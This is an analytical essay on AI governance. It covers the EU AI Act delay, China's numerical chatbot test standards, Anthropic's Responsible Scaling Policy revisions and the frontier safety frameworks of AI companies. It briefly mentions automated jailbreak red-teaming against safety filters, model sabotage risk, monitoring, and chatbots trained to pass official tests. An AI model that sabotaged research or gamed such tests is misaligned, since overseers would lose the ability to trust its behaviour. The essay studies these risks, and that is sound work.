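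Supporters of the delay argue that companies cannot sensibly prepare for an unfinished test. Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. Civil-society groups opposed the wider package as a rollback of digital rights. For them, the delay means that people whom faulty software rejects for a job or a loan will go another 16 months without the Act's full protection. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the policy professor Philip Haynes, describes the dispute as being about how to balance innovation and competitiveness against public protection.

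Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism of the amendment, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. Lawyers at White & Case also say the extension does not materially reduce the work companies have to do.

Raposo is right that the delay does not make Article 10 any clearer, but the standards were meant to do that, and the people drafting them did need more time. The greater weakness is that the new dates no longer depend on whether the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to choose between enforcing vague duties and postponing again. As with the car exhaust limits, a late postponement also hurts the companies that prepared best. A company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 has less reason to hurry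 next time.

The Omnibus also replaced another guarantee with a requirement to make an effort. Companies must now take measures that support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

### China drops "true and accurate"

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. In DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), generated content "shall be true and accurate", and companies also had to be able to ensure the accuracy of their training data. If a chatbot produced something that broke the rules, the company had three months to retrain the model or otherwise prevent a repeat. Penalties included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and suspension of the service.

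Nobody knew how to build such a chatbot. A language model composes text from patterns in its training data, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Retraining makes a particular mistake less likely but cannot guarantee that no user will ever trigger it again. Taken literally, the draft would also have banned chatbots from writing fairy tales.

The final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, instead require companies to "employ effective measures" to make their output more accurate and reliable (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Companies have a similar duty to improve their training data. The final version drops the three-month deadline and the specific fines, and it no longer covers research or services that are not open to the public.

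Chinese AI experts had objected to guaranteeing the truth of billions of pieces of training data, according to *China's censors back down on generative AI*, by the German research institute MERICS. MERICS counts the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. It also points to China's rivalry with the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, told AFP that many of the strictest controls had given way to the aim of promoting development (Teng, 2023). Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider loosening of China's AI restrictions from 2022 to early 2025 to help economic growth. So the government had two reasons to retreat, since the criterion could not be met and enforcing it would have damaged an industry it wanted to grow.

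China's highest court has since taken a similar approach to liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that under the court's guidance, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm the software causes only if the provider is at fault.

### Pass marks for chatbots

"Effective measures" is as vague as "the best extent possible", but China soon set numerical criteria for some of the duties. Its cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in early 2024 to support the 2023 rules, according to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*. A national standard based on that document took effect on 1 November 2025, and officials use it when they register and evaluate public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an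 English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The remaining two apply only to sensitive services such as medical or financial information. The main text requires 90% of answers to be free of these risks. The other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods.

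| What assessors test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 bad items in 4,000 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable | 2 million bad items in 100 million |
| Answers, checked by people and separately by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks | 100 bad answers |
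| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

A company must also sample a source, such as a website, before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

These tests are practical, since marking 1,000 answers at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. The sample is also large enough to separate good models from slightly worse ones. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would pass about 99% of such tests, while one at 88% would pass about 3%.

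The two refusal tests work well together. A company could pass the first with a useless chatbot that refused every question, but that chatbot would fail the second.

A model can pass and still fail badly in one area, because the standard requires a minimum number of questions on each risk but no minimum score for each. The test questions come from a bank of at least 2,000, with at least 20 on each of the seven risks to other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to health. Suppose a company writes exactly 2,000 questions, with 20 on each of these seven risks. Those 140 questions are 7% of the bank, so a random test of 1,000 will include about 70 of them. A chatbot that answers all 70 badly and everything else well will score 93% and still pass.

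A model that just meets the 90% pass mark can give bad answers much less often than one time in ten in ordinary use, because the test questions are meant to provoke them. The 90% also applies to what the model itself produces, before any filter. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day, and one in 1,000 is as provocative as the test. At the pass mark, the model would answer 1,000 of those 10,000 provocative questions badly each day. If a filter stopped 90% of the bad answers, 100 would reach users. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues suggest that trained refusals may be too unreliable for strict information controls. They note that Chinese services such as WeChat have spent years developing ways to block content, which chatbot companies can use as a second barrier.

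There is no pass mark for an ordinary chatbot's accuracy, which was the subject of the original demand. Assessors instead check that the company's technical plans include measures to improve accuracy. A general chatbot could invent a court case or get a date wrong and still pass, because an error counts against it only if it falls under another risk, such as false and harmful information. Gross factual errors are a separate risk only for the sensitive services. China therefore ended up with a process standard for accuracy, much as Europe did for errors in data, but this may change. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities were building a benchmark that would cover hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact.

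China went from a draft law to numerical tests in less than a year, while many of Europe's standards were unfinished five years after the Commission's proposal. The comparison is a little unfair because the Chinese tests cover one family of products, while the European standards have to work for everything from exam marking to medical devices. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business also helped draft the Chinese standard, which probably made them more likely to meet its pass marks.

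### Training for the exam

Companies can practise for numerical tests. According to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, specialised agencies in China now train chatbots to pass the government's ideological tests. Approval may also take more preparation than the standard suggests. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, reported that the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them political.

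The standard itself encourages some of this by suggesting that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Companies have to update the banks used in the assessment every month, but the test method does not require questions that the model has never seen. Practice is useful if the model learns to handle a whole subject, but if it learns only the wording of the questions, its score will be too high. The press reports cannot show which happens more often. To find out, somebody would have to test the same chatbots on official questions and new ones on the same subjects, then compare the scores.

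It is also unclear how closely companies follow the standard. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry. In December 2026 the cybersecurity police said that more than 60% of the AI companies they had inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data (Faisal 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). The police did not say how many companies they had inspected.

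Outsiders can rarely check the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Results for only nine were available by launch. The companies may have privately tested many of the models without published results.

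### Censorship and the design of the tests

A well-designed test can serve a bad purpose. Some of the 31 risks, such as defamation and leaks of personal information, would worry regulators almost anywhere. Listing others, such as harming the national image, protects the Communist Party from criticism. A chatbot could lose marks for accurately describing the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, and could pass if it gave a false official account instead. Even the duty to improve accuracy refers partly to "mainstream perception", which can differ from the truth. Refusing to talk about politics is not enough either, because the questions a chatbot should answer include some on China's political system and history.

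A score of 93% therefore measures both user protection and compliance with censorship, and nobody can separate the two without the results for each risk. The political aims may also help explain why China had numerical tests so early, since the government was unwilling to allow public chatbots without them. However, Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that some officials worry too much control will leave China behind in AI.

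Another government could keep the sampling, pass marks and paired refusal tests and replace the list of risks, but it would also have to reconsider the numbers. Answering 15 of 300 forbidden questions may be tolerable if the answers are only rude. If the questions asked how to make a nerve agent, a poisoner would need only one good answer, so the same failure rate would be far too high.

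## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to address large-scale harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a chatbot helped somebody build. The company published the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. No law required it to adopt the policy. Anthropic set the criteria, judged whether it met them, and could change them afterwards.

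### Safety levels and an implied pause

In the first version, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make dangerous weapons. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. It expected some of their safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them.

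Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable.

In the 2023 policy, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government to regulate. If a careless but well-meaning rival was about to release a model that could help make a biological weapon, with no filters, Anthropic would have had to keep its own filters under the 2023 wording but could have weakened them under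 the later one.

### Compliance before the rewrite

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one domain, it had only rough predictions for the sixfold safety margin.

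The missing techniques matter more than the three days. They included letting a model write out its reasoning and keeping the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Testers who allow only one attempt would therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could get the model to do. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in an internal report and thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

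Anthropic then relaxed several of the rules it had broken. It lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter one had made teams rush, and dropped the requirement for a fixed safety margin. Still, it had reported a delay of only three days, which suggests that it did not treat the policy as a formality.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, saying that capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. Two months later it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The old promise would have required it to define tests for ASL-4 by then.

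On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of novices using an unfiltered model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Anthropic may be right about the probabilities, but a single insider who stole and published the weights would give the same novices an unfiltered model.

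Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good case that the model was below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Nine months later, despite a large laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time one finishes. The policy had nevertheless worked as intended. Anthropic reached a threshold, or came too close to tell, and put the promised safeguards in place, which was a burden it could manage.

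A threshold for automated research raised similar doubts. It covered models that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a structured case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful aims of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement to write the case.

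### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, so it could not use them to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards it had sketched for the most capable models were very hard for one company to provide.

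For the last point, it relied on RAND's work on protecting model weights, which defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 (SL4) stops routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 (SL5) stops even their top-priority operations.

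RAND judged only SL5 "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, the next security standard in Anthropic's old policy, ASL-4, corresponded to SL4. RAND's judgment therefore does not show that the company's next requirement was technically unattainable. The argument against SL4 is instead that reaching it in time would have meant slowing down so much that Anthropic would lose its place among the leading developers.

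Anthropic made that claim explicitly, arguing that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning is plausible, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and its strength depends on whether Anthropic's safety research prevents more harm than its models add.

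Anthropic could also have kept the pause and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would meet them easily. It rejected this option because such loose definitions would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. The table summarises version 3.4, the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

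| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security around SL4 |
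| Being able to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, better searches for jailbreaks, and published reports that outsiders review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves, probably with security around SL4 |

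Anthropic's recommendations no longer list specific safeguards for future models, because the company had found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make something close to a safety case. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions before continuing. Anthropic may rarely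 have evidence this strong, because companies keep much of the relevant information secret. The second promise also would not apply if even one of those competitors could not make the argument.

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not have them, but now begins with weaker ones that it will raise if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

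Anthropic has replaced the implied pause with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover important models that only its own staff can use as well as those on sale, and Anthropic must explain in them why the benefits justify the risks. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the company's directors, must both approve the report.

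Four more revisions followed between April and July 2026. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new types of weapons. The July version requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public report, but also lets it show the full text to as few as 200 employees, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance. On 2 December 2026 the July version was still the latest on Anthropic's policy page.

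### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long personal defence of it the day it came out. In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this one. He therefore knows how people at Anthropic responded to the policy, but he is defending his own work and his employer, and outsiders cannot check much of what he describes.

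Karnofsky argues that a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and worth achieving even if circumstances change. In the old policy, Anthropic instead required the safeguards it thought would make the risk low, without knowing whether it could provide them.

Karnofsky's best example of the policy's influence is resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic's main defence is a set of AI filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which read users' questions and the model's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised the filters largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was organisational. Engineers had to build the filters into products without making the products slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get companies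 that resell Claude to run the same filters. Any of these teams could have weakened the defence by putting other priorities first. Because the company had publicly declared the goal, anyone who endangered it met opposition. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this much resistance to jailbreaks without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

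The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection allows one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on preventing weight theft drew effort away from dull, general improvements that would have protected against many more threats.

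Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded such employees, a goal he considers not very ambitious and thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data. With the May 2025 change, Anthropic adopted the easier interpretation.

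Karnofsky gives ASL-4 as an example of a goal that did harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He could see no way to protect a model from state hackers by then, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security step by step and hope they would never have to meet the standard, and the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared.

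The requirement also distorted risk assessment, because admitting that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced a pause. Karnofsky, who saw little public benefit in such a pause, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. His account of this pressure deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer. He does not think the pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

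He compares the two kinds of goal to running a 5-kilometre race. A runner who aims for a personal best will finish faster than one who aims for a world record.

His evidence comes from one company, though, and the goals differed in more than achievability. Anthropic had described ASL-3 in detail but had barely described ASL-4, so people may have lost their sense of urgency partly because they didn't know what to build.

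Karnofsky also considered keeping the old policy and invoking its exception when needed. Some people hoped that this would alarm the public and lead to regulation. He expected it to have little effect, because there could be a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Other developers would only learn that they could scrap such promises once they became inconvenient.

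### Broken promises, money and rivals

Many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and some accused Anthropic of breaking it. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy and that the text allowed exceptions, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave. Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because releasing one under the old policy would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also point out that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, which a Risk Report cannot do. However, they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

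In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. His conclusion is a little too harsh, since the policy still requires ASL-3 protections, regular reports and, in a few situations, a delay, but it is right about most release decisions. Under Anthropic's procedures, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

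Anthropic can also change the policy whenever its board agrees, after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky says revision is harder than this sounds, because he began pushing for the rewrite a year before it appeared. The four later revisions took an average of five weeks each, but they were much smaller. Some strengthened outside oversight, so frequent revision does not by itself mean the policy is getting weaker.

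The timing is more troubling, because Anthropic removed the promise to define ASL-4 tests, the protection against some insiders and the lower research threshold shortly before each would have applied, or when the company could barely rule out that it already did. Each decision had a reasonable explanation. The record is consistent with a company adjusting its rules to fit its own performance, but also with one that wrote its rules in 2023, without knowing what it could achieve, and corrected them when the difficulties became clear.

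Anthropic's financial interest makes it harder to give the company the benefit of the doubt. A pause would cost it revenue, and in October 2026 it filed plans to sell shares to the public. Karnofsky says he wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", because expensive rules with small benefits cause resentment and lead people to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. This danger seems real, given the hospitals that recorded full compliance with a checklist their surgeons had not completed. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic rejected a safeguard because it would achieve little or because it would cost more than the company wanted to pay.

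Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum budget or staffing level for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. The argument that competitors would overtake Anthropic does not explain why it left these out.

They also argued that a company that blames its retreat on a lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company added a goal in October of proposing policies on how fast AI research should proceed, and in November Amodei set out principles for legislation.

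Karnofsky did not believe that a policy like this would make any leading company unilaterally stop or significantly slow its development, so he saw little harm in the signal that admitting this sent to rivals. He preferred a reasoned revision in February to a sudden one when the rule became inconvenient. He hopes that companies will now compete over the quality of their reports and goals, which outsiders can compare. He acknowledges that the policy does not force other companies that copy it to write good reports.

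Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports because a model can be dangerous before its release, and no other leading company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They also prefer the Roadmap's specific goals to the undefined promises of ASL-4. Their final judgement depends on how other companies respond and on whether Anthropic does what it now says it will do.

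### How the Roadmap goals turned out

By late October 2026 six of the goals had reached an outcome. The table uses the records that Anthropic keeps of its earlier goals.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects running by 2 April |
| Study how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a prototype of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Substantially achieved, but with little work on physical security |
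| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own filters and compared it with participants in its bug bounties between April and September. Both attempted the same eight questions on three generations of filters, for a total of 24 contests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported a comparison only for the biological filters. A better attacker helps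 Anthropic find weaknesses, but its success does not show that the filters can withstand the best attackers elsewhere.

Anthropic postponed the secure research environment because it moved people to more general security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and was starting to introduce some of the controls. Karnofsky wanted the new policy to allow this kind of change in priorities, whereas the old policy might have kept those people working on the less useful project.

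The goal for the constitution, a public document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, is less reassuring. In July the company relaxed its deadline for publishing changes to the document from 90 days after relevant internal updates to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text. In October it retired the whole goal. It had regularly reported how well its models followed the constitution, but had tested its own methods less extensively than it intended.

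Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed. That could mean the checks were redundant, or that they were bad at finding problems. Anthropic could find out which by planting violations in the data and seeing whether the checks caught them, but its update does not mention such a test.

The policy commits Anthropic to try not to make its goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Anthropic gave other reasons for the changes in 2026 and published the old wording so that readers could see what had changed. It met most of its goals, which supports Karnofsky's claim that achievable targets get work done even without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose the goals itself and had rated in advance its chances of meeting them. The largest, a broad improvement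 in security, is not due until July 2027. Several of the completed goals were to produce reports and prototypes, which reduce risk only if the company acts on them.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

One way AI can cross the new policy's threshold for automated research is by doubling the pace of AI progress. The policy gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

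Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July. Suppose progress would slow to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. The July version makes clear that this does not count, because Anthropic wants to detect progress that reinforces itself and speeds up.

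In its August Risk Report the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, against 81-fold at the threshold, and no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to be sure of that difference.

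On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count acceleration it expects but has not yet observed.

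According to Williams and Freund, the new threshold began as Anthropic's working definition of the higher of its two old research thresholds. The wording has changed since, but under the old policy a similar finding would have forced the company to build security that Karnofsky thought it could not build in time, pause, or use the exception for careless competitors. The conflict he had predicted would probably have arrived less than nine months after the rewrite. This supports his view that the old requirement was unrealistic, but it also means that Anthropic removed its strongest promise shortly before that promise would have become hard to keep.

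Karnofsky had also predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about its models once honesty no longer triggered a pause. The November statement fits that prediction, but securities law could also explain it, because companies that mislead investors face penalties. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The forecasts behind the decision are not public either, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was right.

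It is also unclear what the decision requires. Outside review is required when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and the promises about competitors also depend on such models. Anthropic has met the threshold because of its expected pace of progress, but has not said that any existing model has crossed it. It told investors that it was still working out the implications.

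Twenty days later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reported. The policy allowed this but did not clearly require it. Pausing general release can keep dangerous abilities away from the public, but it does much less to reduce the danger this threshold is meant to address, which comes from models doing research inside Anthropic.

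## How far AI companies keep the safety rules they write for themselves

Anthropic rewrote its policy because the old one required safeguards that it did not expect to have in time. A company can avoid that problem by promising so little, or so vaguely, that almost anything it does complies. Many frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models, are almost that limited or vague. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the wording now matters legally too.

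### What twelve frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

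These scores look dismal partly because the researchers compared a young industry with much older ones. They therefore also calculated that a company copying the best competitor's practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. As with the EPA's limits based on the cleanest plants, it may be impossible to match the best on everything at once. That is less of a problem here, because appointing a risk officer does not make it harder to publish a clear threshold.

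| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. To address the danger of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits, although other industries have used these for decades.

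Many of the promises are also hard to check. For example, a company that says it "may consider" a pause if risks become "severe" could carry on without even discussing one and not clearly break its word. Stelling and colleagues accept that such flexibility can be sensible while the technology is uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks are more useful for companies improving their own practices than for outsiders trying to hold them to account. The study graded only what companies had written, so a careless company with a good document would score better than a careful one with a poor document.

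### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-generated content and protecting unreleased model weights. The researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for anything the companies had published by the end of 2024 that showed they met each one.

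OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so those six were apparently possible to meet and document.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged only about half marks on the commitment's three indicators.

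The study measures how much companies can show publicly, which may be quite different from how much they do. The researchers counted only what companies disclosed themselves, and ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and they had good reasons not to reveal their defences to potential thieves. Some of the 16 also build few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be sufficient and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

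### Doing less when competitors do less

OpenAI adopted its current *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. A model reaches the High threshold in one of three areas if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

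Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, works similarly. It identifies critical capability levels, and the company's own governance bodies decide whether a safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither company sets a numerical limit on the risk it would accept.

Both companies also leave themselves room to do less if competitors do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's clause is broader and does not include these four conditions. The company describes some protections as recommendations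 for the whole industry, and says its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules.

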